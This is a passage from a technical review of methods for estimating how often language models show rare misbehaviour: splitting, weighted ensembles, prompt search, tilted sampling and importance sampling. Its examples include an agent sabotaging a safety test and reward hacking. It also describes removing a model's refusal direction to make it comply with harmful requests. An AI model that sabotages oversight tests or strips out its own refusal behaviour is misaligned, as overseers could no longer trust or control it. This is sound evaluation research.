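Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often an agent sabotages a safety test it has been asked to improve. They run 1,000 tasks from the start, and in 50 of them the agent's reasoning mentions that it could weaken the test, so the first probability is 5%. They save those 50 trajectories up to that remark and sample 20 continuations from each, for 1,000 in total. In 20 of these the agent writes down a plan to do so, so the second probability is 2%. They then sample 50 continuations from each plan, and 100 of the 1,000 end in sabotage, so the third probability is 10%. The estimate is 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000.

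The target model generates all the text, so the branches are on-policy. Like prefilling, branching requires software that can continue a partial answer. For an agent, the evaluator also needs a copy of its files and tools as they were at each branching point.

### Keeping every run, with a weight

In the sabotage example, the evaluator abandons the 950 runs that never mention weakening the test. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method from molecular simulation that keeps some of the unpromising runs too. The method starts with $N$ empty responses, each with weight $1/N$, and the unaltered model extends them all by a few tokens at a time. At each checkpoint, the program sorts the partial responses into bins and gives every occupied bin about the same number of responses, copying some and dropping others. If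 a bin has total weight $W$ and ends up with $n$ responses, each gets weight $W/n$.

Suppose 990 of 1,000 responses look ordinary and 10 look promising. After the checkpoint there are 500 of each. Each ordinary response has a weight of 0.00198 and each promising one 0.00002, so the two groups' total weights are still 0.99 and 0.01. The final estimate is the sum of the weights of the responses that show the behaviour. Liu and colleagues prove that this estimate is unbiased whatever rule sorts the responses into bins, but a poor rule makes it less precise.

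Liu and colleagues' main experiment shows how much the rule for grouping partial texts matters. A 33-million-parameter model continued a children's story, and a classifier scored the result for toxicity. For one opening, about 1.24 in 100,000 stories were toxic. When the partial stories were grouped by toxicity score, the method did worse than direct sampling, which would have needed only 0.38 times as many samples for the same precision. With random groups, direct sampling would have needed only 0.18 times as many. The best version grouped early text by the model's internal activations and later text by toxicity score. Direct sampling would have needed 2.16 times as many samples to match its precision.

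A doubling of efficiency is modest, and single estimates were still very rough. With 14,336 samples per run, the best version's estimates had a standard deviation of about 1.6 times the true rate. The average over 40 runs came within 5% of the reference value, but this close agreement is partly luck, because an average with that spread has a standard error of about 25% and the reference value comes from about 13 hits in a million direct samples.

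The same method estimated how often Llama-3.1-8B answers harmful requests, using 1,024 samples per run. Splitting helps little when a behaviour is common enough to count directly. In two categories with rates of 2.6% and 3.8%, its estimates varied at least as much as those from direct sampling would have. For illegal goods, where the rate was 0.25%, the standard deviation was 0.07 percentage points, compared with about 0.16 for direct sampling, though the 0.07 comes from only five runs.

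An evaluator who changes the definition of the behaviour can re-score the existing samples. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold for another story, which raised the true rate from 4.4 to 28.9 in 100,000. The versions that used activations gave average estimates within about 2% of the new rate when the old samples were re-scored. Two methods that sample from an altered model gave estimates about 60% too low, because their samples had concentrated on the original, narrower event.

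### A score that rises before the behaviour

The toxicity score failed early on because the first few words of a toxic story look much like those of any other, so sorting by it meant copying and dropping stories almost at random. Splitting needs a score that predicts where the text is heading. The ideal score is $q_t$ from the resampling section, the probability that the behaviour will occur given the text so far. Nobody knows $q_t$ in advance, and estimating it for every partial run would take more compute than direct sampling. The evaluator therefore needs a score that takes less compute and rises and falls with $q_t$.

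A yes-or-no judge can't be used to define intermediate stages, because every run scores zero until one misbehaves. Researchers have to construct a graded measure instead, such as how far an agent has got towards acquiring a password it shouldn't have.

Splitting misses cases where the behaviour occurs without the warning signs used to define the early stages. In the sabotage example, an agent that weakens the test without first writing a plan is not counted, so the product gives only the rate of planned sabotage, which is a lower bound on the natural rate. The evaluator can look for unplanned cases by running some of the abandoned trajectories to the end, but this is direct sampling and is no more precise.

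Weights remove the bias, but the estimate is still unreliable. Suppose sudden sabotage occurs once in 10,000 ordinary-looking runs, and half of the 1,000 responses have moved to a promising bin where it never occurs. The 500 ordinary ones have about a 5% chance of producing a case, compared with 10% for 1,000 direct samples. About 95% of the time the estimate would be zero, and a single case would put it at about 2 in 1,000, which is twenty times too high.

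Evaluators can test a score on a related but more common behaviour. They take saved trajectories with high and low scores at the same point, sample continuations from both, and compare how often the behaviour follows. If the two frequencies are close, branching on the score won't reduce the amount of sampling needed. A good result is still only indirect evidence that the score works for the rare behaviour.

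### Splitting over prompts

When the rare event depends on what the user writes, the evaluator has to branch from prompts. This is harder, because the evaluator must change a prompt slightly without drifting away from the stated distribution. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called RareTrap, which represents a prompt by 200 random numbers, each from a standard normal distribution. A fixed formula turns these numbers into 40 points in the embedding space of a small "surrogate" model, where each token has its own position, and the token nearest each point goes into the prompt. Changing the numbers slightly gives a related prompt, and the normal distribution gives every prompt a definite probability.

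The target model receives only the finished text, so RareTrap works through an ordinary API. It needs no access to weights, activations or token probabilities. Eshra and colleagues measured two behaviours that waste computing power. One is running on for at least 20,000 tokens. The other is repetition, scored as

$$r_{\text{rep}} = 1 - D_2 D_3 D_4$$

where $D_n$ is the share of $n$-token sequences in the response that are distinct. If half the pairs, triples and quadruples were distinct, the score would be 0.875. The researchers set the threshold at 0.99. Both scores are graded, and a prompt that produces an unusually long answer is a reasonable place to look for one that produces an endless answer.

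One pass begins with 1,000 random prompts. The program keeps the 100 with the highest-scoring responses as seeds and takes the lowest score among them as the first threshold. From each seed it builds a chain of nine more prompts. At every step it proposes small changes to the 200 numbers, filtered so that they still follow the normal distribution, and sends the new prompt to the target model. If the response reaches the threshold, the chain moves to the new prompt, and if not, it counts the old one again. The seeds and their chains make a new set of 1,000, drawn approximately from the prompts that pass the threshold. The program repeats this until at least a tenth of a set reaches the target score. If $n_F$ prompts in the last of $m$ sets do so, the estimate is

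$$\hat p = 0.1^{\,m-1}\times\frac{n_F}{1000}$$

For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the successive thresholds were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and about a third of the fourth set reached 20,000. The estimated probability is therefore 0.001 × 0.335, or 3.35 in 10,000. At medium effort, with a target of 6,000 tokens, the estimate was 2.33 in 10,000. Each estimate took 3,700 evaluations, with 1,000 for the first set and 900 for each of the other three. GPT-5.4 passed 20,000 tokens on 1.3% of prompts, and in nearly all of those responses its hidden reasoning used up the whole allowance, so the user would have received no text.

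The open models always output the most probable token, so only the prompt is random. The commercial models sampled their outputs at random, so their rates reflect randomness in both the prompt and the output. Those rates also include the effect of the provider's safety filter, which blocked 73% of the initial prompts to Sonnet.

Eshra and colleagues checked RareTrap against direct sampling in four configurations, two for each behaviour, running RareTrap five times in each. In all four, the average of the five runs fell within the 95% interval from direct sampling, as did most single runs. Eshra and colleagues claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities that these checks cover.

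*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* applies the same sequence of thresholds to a model's activations instead of its prompts. It uses gradients to choose the small changes, which requires access to the model's weights.

### What 3,700 evaluations buy

At a rate of 3.35 in 10,000, an evaluator who ran 3,700 direct samples would expect about one hit and would have a 29% chance of seeing none. To see what splitting could achieve at best, suppose that all 1,000 members of every set were independent. The squared relative errors of the stages then add up:

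$$\left(\frac{\operatorname{SE}(\hat p)}{p}\right)^2 \approx \sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{1-p_j}{N p_j}$$

Three stages with a probability of 0.1 contribute 0.009 each, and the final one, at 0.335, contributes 0.002. The total of 0.029 corresponds to a relative error of 17%. Direct sampling would need about 100,000 runs for the same error, 28 times as many. The advantage grows for rarer events. In the same ideal case, estimating a rate of one in a million with a relative error of 23% would take 5,500 evaluations, compared with about 18 million direct samples.

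The real gain is smaller because the members of a chain resemble their seed. RareTrap adjusts the size of its changes so that chains accept about 30% of them, so many members of a set are exact repeats. If each chain of ten counted as a single sample after the first set, the relative error for Sonnet would be about 46%, which direct sampling could match with about 14,000 runs. The error could be larger still, since the 100 seeds at a late stage may all descend from a few of the original prompts. Trajectories have the same problem, because if one of the 20 sabotage plans is unusually easy to carry out, all 50 of its continuations share that advantage.

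The safest way to measure this error is to repeat the whole procedure from new random prompts and see how much the estimates vary. Eshra and colleagues give no error bar for the Sonnet estimates, which are also not guaranteed to be right on average. Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014), in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case*, prove that adaptive splitting is unbiased if each replacement is an exact, independent draw from above the current threshold, but short chains only approximate such draws.

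Tied scores cause another error. In one test with Qwen3-14B, the first two thresholds were both 275 tokens. Every prompt in the second set had already reached 275, so the true probability of that step was 1. The formula multiplies by 0.1 for each completed stage, which would have made the estimate ten times too low. Eshra and colleagues give no estimate for that test, and they say the current version of RareTrap doesn't correct for ties. An evaluator can spot a repeated threshold in the list, but a partial tie, where 200 prompts rather than 100 reach the threshold, is easier to miss.

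### An artificial set of prompts

The prompts are built by picking the token nearest to each of 40 random points, which isn't how users write. The surrogate model determines which tokens come up, and Eshra and colleagues say that replacing it changed the estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano-9B ran past 20,000 tokens on 54.5% of prompts built from its own embeddings but on 0.93% of those built from Qwen3-0.6B's, a nearly 60-fold difference. Lengthening the prompts from 20 tokens to 80 also lowered one estimate for Qwen3-14B from 1% to under 0.1%.

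The model's rate differs between surrogates because each defines a different distribution of prompts, not because of sampling error. Eshra and colleagues describe their results as controlled reference measures, not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. The results would be hard to read as deployment estimates, given that Phi-4-reasoning ran past the limit on all 200 of the prompts it received from either surrogate.

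Using the same surrogate for every model lets developers compare the models on the same prompts, but the size of a difference may not carry over to other prompts. Nemotron-3.5-Lightning fell into repetition 1.2 times as often as Qwen3.8-27B when the surrogate was Qwen3-0.6B, and 7 times as often when it was Qwen2.5-0.5B.

To estimate how often the event would occur in deployment, a developer would need prompts that resemble real traffic and a way to vary them. They could train a model to imitate users, then branch from a simulated message by keeping its first half and regenerating the rest. The accuracy of the estimate would be limited by how closely the simulated messages resemble real ones.

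### Tilting the distribution instead of setting thresholds

Thresholds divide runs sharply into those that continue and those that don't. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) make high-scoring outputs gradually more likely. If $\phi(x)$ is the score of an output $x$ and $p(x)$ its probability under the model, they sample from the tilted distribution

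$$p_\lambda(x) = \frac{1}{Z(\lambda)}\, e^{-\lambda \phi(x)}\, p(x)$$

where $Z(\lambda)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. At $\lambda = 0$ this is the model's own distribution, and the more negative $\lambda$ becomes, the more it favours high scores.

To sample from it, the program takes an existing output, cuts it at a random point and has the unaltered model write a new ending. For outputs of fixed length, the model's own probabilities cancel, and the program accepts the new version with probability

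$$\min\{1,\; e^{-\lambda[\phi(x_{\text{new}})-\phi(x_{\text{old}})]}\}$$

At $\lambda=-1$, the program always accepts a version that scores higher, and accepts one that scores two points lower 14% of the time. After many such steps, the outputs follow the tilted distribution. The program runs chains at several values of $\lambda$ so that each covers a different band of scores. MBAR, a technique from computational chemistry, then uses the scores where neighbouring chains overlap to work out the unknown constants $Z(\lambda)$ and remove the tilts.

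Dorman and colleagues used this method to estimate how often an 8-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories writes something very hard to read, as scored by a readability index based on word and sentence length. They gave direct sampling and the tilted chains about 400 million tokens each. Direct sampling produced few or no outputs at the extremes, while the tilted chains covered the whole range and could estimate densities orders of magnitude lower. In the extreme tail, running the chains twice as long changed some of these estimates by nearly 100%, so the researchers trust only their order of magnitude.

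The hard-to-read stories were often highly repetitive rather than sophisticated. In one, a character's name continued as "rurururu" for dozens of syllables, which the index counted as one very long word. Anyone using a severity score for sabotage or deception should also read the high-scoring outputs, because the method finds whatever most often produces a high score. Dorman and colleagues point out that for properties that are almost always zero, researchers will need to build smoothly varying proxies, so tilting needs a graded score, as splitting does.

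### Learning which openings to follow

When no existing score rises early enough, researchers can train one. A judge often scores only complete responses, which leaves a sequential method nothing to select on partway through. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) addresses this problem. Ideally, the method would keep each opening in proportion to its probability under the model multiplied by $q_t$, the chance that the behaviour follows. It trains a "twist" function to approximate $q_t$ from the partial text. The function can also guide the choice of the next token. Samples then come from a learned proposal instead of the target model, and importance weights correct for the difference.

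Developers can use such proposals to reduce a behaviour as well as to measure it. In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) train a proposal to keep finding a model's worst outputs while they train the model to make those outputs less likely. Ordinary training slows down once bad outputs become rare, because it has few examples to correct.

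A learned function doesn't guarantee better measurement. In Liu and colleagues' story experiment, estimates from twisted sequential Monte Carlo had a standard deviation of 4.3 in 100,000, while direct sampling with the same number of samples would have had about 2.9. That comparison leaves out the computation needed for training. On the illegal-goods requests to Llama, twisted sequential Monte Carlo found no harmful answers, so it gave an estimated rate of zero. Liu and colleagues were testing it as a rival to their own method, and more training might have helped. But the function has to learn from examples of the behaviour, and these are scarce because the behaviour is rare, which is also why the evaluator needed the function.

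## Importance sampling from a deliberately altered model

An evaluator can steer a model to make a rare behaviour more common. For example, a model that complies with a harmful request once in 10,000 tries might comply 20% of the time when steered. That 20% is the steered model's rate, but the evaluator can estimate the original model's rate if they know how much the steering changed the probability of each answer. Importance sampling does this by weighting the answers, so one that steering made a thousand times more likely counts for a thousandth as much.

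### Undoing the effect of the steering

Let $p$ be the target model and $q$ the proposal, here the steered model. Let $h(x)$ be 1 if the judge says that output $x$ shows the behaviour, and 0 if not. Multiplying and dividing by $q$ leaves the natural rate on a prompt $c$ unchanged:

$$P(B \mid c) = \sum_x p(x \mid c)\,h(x) = \sum_x q(x \mid c)\,\frac{p(x \mid c)}{q(x \mid c)}\,h(x)$$

The last expression is an average over the proposal's outputs. So the evaluator samples $n$ outputs from the proposal and averages their weighted scores:

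$$\hat P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\,h(x_i), \qquad w(x) = \frac{p(x \mid c)}{q(x \mid c)}$$

Each term has an expected value of $P(B \mid c)$, so the estimate is unbiased for any steering and any number of samples. As with weighted splitting, unbiasedness doesn't make a single estimate reliable.

To find a weight, the software runs the unaltered model over the finished answer and reads off the probability the model assigns to each token. This is much quicker than generating the answer, because the model can process all the tokens at once.

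Suppose a request has only two possible harmful answers, a grudging one and an eager one. The target model gives the grudging answer 8 times in 100,000 and the eager one twice. The steered model gives them 4% and 16% of the time. A grudging answer then has a weight of 0.00008/0.04, or 0.002, and an eager one 0.00002/0.16, or 0.000125. In 500 samples from the steered model, the evaluator would expect 20 grudging answers and 80 eager ones. Their weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the target model's true rate of 1 in 10,000, even though steering made the eager answer more common than the grudging one.

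The weights also limit the error from much of the nonsense that strong steering can produce. If the judge misclassifies garbled text as the behaviour, the false hit has little effect on the estimate as long as the unaltered model would almost never produce that text. Fluent refusals that the judge misclassifies are a bigger danger, because the unaltered model produces them often and they get large weights.

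The method's one formal condition is that the proposal must be able to produce the behaviour being measured. Angell and colleagues require the proposal to give a positive probability to every output that is possible under the target. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) requires this only for outputs that show the behaviour, so a proposal that never refuses would be acceptable. Ordinary steering satisfies the condition, since a language model gives every token some probability. But if the evaluator samples from the proposal with a setting that excludes unlikely tokens, harmful answers containing those tokens can never appear, and the estimate will omit them without any sign of an error.

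Importance sampling can also work on prompts. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, searched for inputs that lead a small transformer to a rare output and found this more accurate than direct sampling or extrapolating from the model's activations. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* notes that weighting a prompt requires its exact probability under the stated distribution. Nobody knows that probability for prompts from real users, whereas the model supplies it for outputs.

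### The ideal proposal

The best proposal would produce only outputs that show the behaviour, in the same proportions as the target model does:

$$q_{\text{opt}}(x \mid c) = \frac{p(x \mid c)\,h(x)}{P(B \mid c)}$$

Every sample would then be a hit with weight exactly $P(B \mid c)$, so a single sample would give the true rate. In the two-answer example, this proposal would give the grudging answer 80% of the time and the eager one 20%.

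Evaluators can't sample directly from the ideal proposal, which is the target model's distribution restricted to bad outputs. Running the target model and keeping only the bad outputs would be direct sampling again, and the formula for the ideal proposal contains the rate they are trying to find. The ideal is still useful as a standard for real proposals. A good proposal produces the behaviour often and keeps its different forms in roughly their natural proportions.

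### What 500 samples could achieve

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, give the standard formula for the variance. For a yes-or-no behaviour it is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat P) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_{x} \frac{p(x \mid c)^2}{q(x \mid c)}\,h(x) - P^2\right)$$

where $P$ is short for $P(B \mid c)$. The formula is easier to read if we separate how often the proposal produces a hit from how much the weights of the hits vary. Let $Q$ be the proposal's hit rate and $v$ the standard deviation of the hits' weights divided by their mean. Then

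$$\left(\frac{\operatorname{SE}(\hat P)}{P}\right)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{1+v^2}{Q} - 1\right)$$

If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, the proposal shows the behaviour in 20% of runs, and all hits have equal weights ($v = 0$), then 500 samples give a squared relative error of $(5-1)/500 = 0.008$, or a relative error of about 9%. Direct sampling would need 1.25 million runs for the same precision, 2,500 times as many.

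Published savings are far smaller. Angell and colleagues report in their conference abstract that importance sampling matches direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Uneven importance weights could account for most of the gap.

### Uneven weights

In the two-answer example, the 20 grudging answers carry 80% of the total weight, so the estimate depends much more on whether a run contains 15 or 25 of them than on the number of eager answers. With this proposal, the relative error from 500 samples is 17%, nearly twice the ideal 9%, though the hit rate is the same.

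The effective sample size expresses this loss as a number of equally weighted samples:

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

A hundred hits with equal weights have an ESS of 100. The 20 grudging and 80 eager answers have an ESS of about 31, so they are equivalent to about 31 equally weighted hits. If 99 hits had a weight of 1 and one had a weight of 99, the ESS would be about four.

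Researchers usually apply this formula to all the samples. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (2018), which traces it to a 1992 derivation by Kong, calls it a loose approximation because it ignores the quantity being estimated. This matters a lot for rare behaviour because the weights of the refusals add nothing to the estimate, yet a high ESS over 500 samples could come almost entirely from the 400 refusals. The evaluator should calculate the ESS over the hits alone. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) adds that the figure is unreliable when the weights have a heavy tail, meaning that very large values are rare but common enough to dominate the variance.

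The table shows how many direct samples it takes to match the precision of each sample from a proposal with a 20% hit rate. The columns differ in how many equally weighted hits would give the same precision as 100 actual hits from the proposal.

| Natural rate | Worth 100 | Worth 10 | Worth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 25 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 250 | 20 | 2 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2,500 | 200 | 20 |
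| 1 in a million | 250,000 | 20,000 | 2,000 |

At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a 20-fold saving means that a hundred hits are worth only one. This takes less variation in the weights than one might expect. If the logarithms of the weights follow a normal distribution, hits lose 99% of their value when a typical weight differs from the median by a factor of about nine. Fifty steered tokens could produce nearly this much variation if each typically raised or lowered the weight by a factor of 1.35.

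The figure of 10 to 20 times also reflects how Angell and colleagues set up the comparison. They used 10,000 direct samples as the reference and 1,000 or 500 importance samples, which gives ratios of 10 and 20. They didn't measure how many direct samples would match the precision of importance sampling at each rate. Their requests also vary widely in how often they get a harmful answer, and for those that get one more often, even equal weights would reduce the number of samples needed by a factor of only about 25. The true reduction may therefore be well above 20 times for some rare behaviours, while for some common ones importance sampling may need more samples than direct sampling.

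Importance sampling can do worse than direct sampling, as the bottom of the saving range in the table's first row shows. In a simple case with normal distributions, the best normal proposal makes a rare event measurable with far fewer samples, but Beh and colleagues conjecture that direct sampling may converge faster once there are enough samples for both methods to work. Owen (2018) says in the lecture slides *Monte Carlo* that importance sampling done well can make an intractable problem easy but can also give infinite variance.

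### Why long outputs are hard

The weight of an answer is a product of one ratio per token, so small changes at each token build up. In the normal example, steering a hundred tokens instead of fifty would raise the number of hits needed to equal one equally weighted hit from 90 to about 8,000.

Chatterjee and Diaconis give a general law for this growth. For a rare behaviour, the number of samples needed is roughly

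$$n \approx e^{D(p_B \| q)}$$

where $p_B$ is the target model's distribution over outputs that show the behaviour, which is the same as the ideal proposal. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, used earlier to compare outcomes after resampling. Well below this number of samples, the estimate is probably much too low, and well above it, the estimate is probably close. How wide the zone between them is depends on how much the logarithm of the weight varies.

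A step in a proof by Beh and colleagues splits the divergence into two parts:

$$D(p_B \| q) = \ln\frac{1}{Q} + D(p_B \| q_B)$$

The term $\ln(1/Q)$ depends only on the hit rate, while $D(p_B \| q_B)$ measures how far the proposal's hits differ from the target's. In the ideal case, this divergence is zero and the threshold is $1/Q$, or 5 samples. With the mix of grudging and eager answers, the divergence is 0.83, which raises the threshold to between 11 and 12 samples. In direct sampling, the proposal is the target, so the divergence is zero and the threshold is $1/P$, or 10,000 samples. An estimate starts to become usable at these thresholds, but reaching a relative error of 9% takes at least a hundred times as many samples.

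Stronger steering usually raises $Q$, but it can also increase the mismatch. If it doubled the hit rate from 20% to 40% and added 3 to the divergence between the hits, the number of samples needed would rise tenfold. Beh and colleagues also prove that collecting many hits doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate.

The divergence is a sum of contributions from every token. If the steering stays on throughout, the divergence grows roughly in proportion to the length of the answer, and the number of samples needed grows exponentially. Chatterjee and Diaconis illustrate this with coin flips, using weighted results from a fair coin to study one that lands heads 70% of the time. Their formula gives about 3,700 samples for sequences of 100 flips and about 14 million for 200 flips, because doubling the length squares the number of samples needed.

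Researchers who train language models by reinforcement learning face the same problem when they reuse text from an earlier version of a model. *Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* (2026) describes the usual solution, which is to correct each token with its own ratio instead of the product of all the ratios. This keeps the variance down, but as *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) explains, it corrects only the choice of each token and not the text before it, which still comes from the earlier version. Training can tolerate the remaining error if the two versions are similar. An evaluator who has deliberately made a model unsafe can't assume it is similar to the original, and so needs the full product.

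### Checking the weights

Evaluators often judge an estimate's precision from the variance of the samples that produced it. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that this can be badly misleading. If the estimate depends on a few outputs with very large weights, a run that misses them all underestimates both the quantity and the variance. In the coin example with 100 flips, the estimated error stayed fairly small throughout a run of up to a million samples but was a poor guide to the actual error.

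They propose instead averaging the largest weight's share of the total over repeated runs, and trusting the estimate only if this average is below some threshold such as 1%. For rare behaviour, it makes sense to calculate the share from the hits alone, as with the effective sample size. Meeting the 1% threshold then takes more than a hundred hits, since a hundred equally weighted hits would give a share of exactly 1%.

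Beh and colleagues prove that estimates converge only if $w(x)/P$ becomes small compared with $n$ for an output that the target model wrote itself. As another check, an evaluator who has found a harmful answer by direct sampling could calculate its weight and divide it by the estimated rate. If the weight is 0.05 and the estimated rate is 1 in 10,000, the result is 500. A run of 500 samples would then be too small, because one such answer would double the estimate.

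All these checks use only the sampled outputs. If the proposal rarely produces the behaviour in the way the target usually does, the sample may contain none of the outputs with large weights.

### Building the unsafe model

Angell and colleagues first find the vector. For harmful requests, this is a "refusal direction", which they find using a method Arditi and colleagues published in 2024. They run the target model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and record its activations just before it begins to answer. For each layer and token position, the difference between the average activations for the two sets is a candidate direction. Using another 32 instructions of each kind, they choose a direction whose removal makes the model comply with harmful instructions without much effect on its answers to harmless ones.

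They then take out part of this direction at every layer and token. If $\mathbf{h}$ is the activation and $\mathbf{r}$ the refusal direction, scaled to length 1, the altered activation is

$$\tilde{\mathbf{h}} = \mathbf{h} - \lambda\,\mathbf{r}\,(\mathbf{r}^{\top}\mathbf{h})$$

Setting $\lambda = 1$ removes the refusal direction completely. Angell and colleagues often use a smaller value, because a model with some tendency to refuse stays closer to the target.

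Two further settings bring the proposal closer still. One mixes the steered model with the target at every token:

$$q_{\text{mix}}(x_t) = (1-\alpha)\,q_{\text{steer}}(x_t) + \alpha\,p(x_t)$$

Here each probability depends on the prompt and the text so far. With any $\alpha$ above zero, the proposal can produce any text the target can. Mixing also prevents any one token from multiplying the weight by more than $1/\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, twenty tokens can still multiply the weight by up to about a million, but with $\alpha = 0.9$ the limit is about eight. However, mixing requires running both models for each mixed token.

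The other setting is where the steering stops. The altered model writes the first $t_{\text{switch}}$ tokens and the target model writes the rest. After the switch, every ratio is 1, so the weight stops changing however long the answer becomes. This works well for harmful requests if the choice between refusing and complying usually comes in the first few words.

With switching, the steered model writes an opening $z$ and the target model continues it. The importance weight $p(z \mid c)/q(z \mid c)$ corrects the ordinary prefill test, which ignores how likely the target model is to write that opening itself. EleutherAI's reward-hacking study similarly used prefilled reasoning as a proposal, although its openings accounted for little of the natural rate of reward hacking.

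### Choosing the settings

The evaluator has to choose the steering strength $\lambda$, the mixing share $\alpha$ and the switching point. Angell and colleagues use the cross-entropy method, an established technique for rare events, to search for the available proposal closest to the ideal one, as measured by $D(q_{\text{opt}} \| q)$. The same divergence determines the number of samples needed in Chatterjee and Diaconis's result.

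They start by generating answers with randomly chosen settings. The judge marks the harmful ones, and each gets an importance weight relative to $q_{\text{rand}}$, the combined distribution of all the random settings. For every candidate combination of settings $\phi$, they calculate

$$\hat{L}(\phi) = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(x_i \mid c)}{q_{\text{rand}}(x_i \mid c)}\,h(x_i)\,\ln q_{\phi}(x_i \mid c)$$

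and choose the combination with the lowest value. In effect, they choose the proposal most likely to have written the harmful answers that the target model would write. Trying a new combination takes no new answers, because the software only has to recalculate the probabilities of the existing ones.

Angell and colleagues describe this as minimising the variance, but the settings with the smallest divergence need not have the smallest variance. In the 100-flip coin example, a calculation based on variance would give a sample size of about 2.8 million instead of 3,700. Chatterjee and Diaconis consider variance a poor measure in such cases and suggest choosing proposals by divergence, so the method may be better than one that did minimise the variance.

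The choice of settings also depends on importance weights, so it has the same weakness as the final estimate. If one answer has most of the weight, the pipeline will choose settings that suit that answer. Angell and colleagues chose their settings using 10% of the requests (about 31) and used those settings for all 313. A proposal that suits most requests might be poor for some, so an evaluator should check the effective sample size for each request.

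To test the chosen settings, they compared 500-sample estimates at various steering strengths with the direct-sampling reference. For all the models they examined, those settings gave the lowest mean squared error. If they calculated this error on the raw probabilities, errors on requests with high rates would dominate the average, so the result would be weak evidence about the rarest behaviour.

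A model altered by a system prompt or fine-tuning could also serve as the proposal. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) changes the model's weights. It aims for a proposal that makes every harmful answer more likely by a similar factor, which would keep the importance weights nearly equal. The paper warns that even if harmful answers become more frequent, the estimate can collapse when the proposal gives too little probability to some answers that the target produces.

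### Tests on harmful requests

The main test used the 313 harmful requests and five open models from the repeated-sampling experiment. For each request, Angell and colleagues took 1,000 samples from the chosen proposal and compared the estimate with the rate in 10,000 direct samples. Most estimates were close to that rate. As the number of samples grew, importance sampling also approached that rate faster than direct sampling did.

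The reference is itself rough at the rates that matter most, with a relative error of 100% at a true rate of 1 in 10,000. Agreement with it can confirm little more than the order of magnitude. The same limit applies to the abstract's claim that 500 samples are enough to estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000.

Angell and colleagues also excluded every request for which the 10,000 direct samples contained no harmful answer. This removed almost no requests for Llama-3.2-1B, but it removed 73% for Phi-4 and 82% for Olmo-3-7B, leaving about 56 for the latter. The comparison therefore uses the fewest requests for the models that are hardest to measure by direct sampling.

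Leaving them out also biases the reference. At a true rate of 1 in 10,000, about 37% of requests would have no hits and be excluded, and the average reference for the rest would be 1.6 in 10,000. At a true rate of 1 in 100,000, only about a tenth would remain, each with a reference at least ten times too high. An accurate importance-sampling estimate would look much too low for those requests, so the exclusion can make the method look worse than it is. It also hides any errors on the excluded requests.

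For one request to Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was 5 in a trillion. Importance sampling can produce a number this small because a single hit may have a tiny weight. But checking the estimate by direct sampling would take trillions of answers, and it could be too low because the proposal missed the likelier ways of answering harmfully.

Part of direct sampling's measured disadvantage also depends on an arbitrary choice in how they scored accuracy. They averaged the logarithm of the ratio between each estimate and the reference, which is undefined when an estimate is zero, so they raised every estimate below 1 in a million to that minimum. When the rate is 1 in 10,000, a thousand direct samples contain no hits 90% of the time, and each such result counts as too low by a factor of 100. With a minimum of 1 in 100 million, it would have counted as too low by a factor of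 10,000.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* proposes an error measure that stays finite at zero and lets the evaluator choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates. In its experiments on small transformers, that choice changed which of two methods scored better. Error on a logarithmic scale penalizes an estimate ten times too low and one ten times too high equally, though in a safety evaluation the low estimate is usually more dangerous.

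### Tests on sycophancy and hallucination

In a second set of tests, Angell and colleagues used harmless questions to measure sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) and hallucination (inventing facts) in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with 20 questions per trait. One hallucination question was about the mating habits of the Pacific tree octopus, which doesn't exist.

To build the steering vectors, they had each model answer questions under two system prompts, one encouraging the trait and one asking the model to be helpful. They kept the coherent answers that showed the intended behavior and took the difference in average activations between the two sets. Here they added the vector to the activations instead of removing a direction, and they used the cross-entropy method to choose the layer as well.

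GPT-OSS-120B scored each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. An answer counted as a hit only if both scores were at least 50, so incoherent text couldn't pass as sycophancy.

Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling for both models, both traits and every sample size tested. Its advantage was larger for sycophancy, which was much rarer than hallucination on these questions. The variance formula predicts this, since direct sampling needs more samples as the natural rate falls, while the number importance sampling needs depends on the proposal's hit rate and its mismatch with the original model. But the questions were leading, chosen so that direct sampling could provide a reference. Angell and colleagues note that typical prompts would almost never produce either trait, and they leave tests on simulated ordinary use to future work.

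### Access, reasoning and longer tasks

Steering requires the model's weights, which outside evaluators of commercial models rarely have. But the estimator requires only the probability of each sampled output under both the target and the proposal. Angell and colleagues suggest that future proposals could use prefilling and the probabilities of output tokens, which would let some outsiders apply the method through an API, provided it returns those probabilities as well as text.

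All their tests used small models without extended reasoning, and each conversation had only one user message. They propose an extension to reasoning models but didn't test it. If an output consists of reasoning $r$ and an answer $a$, the weight is

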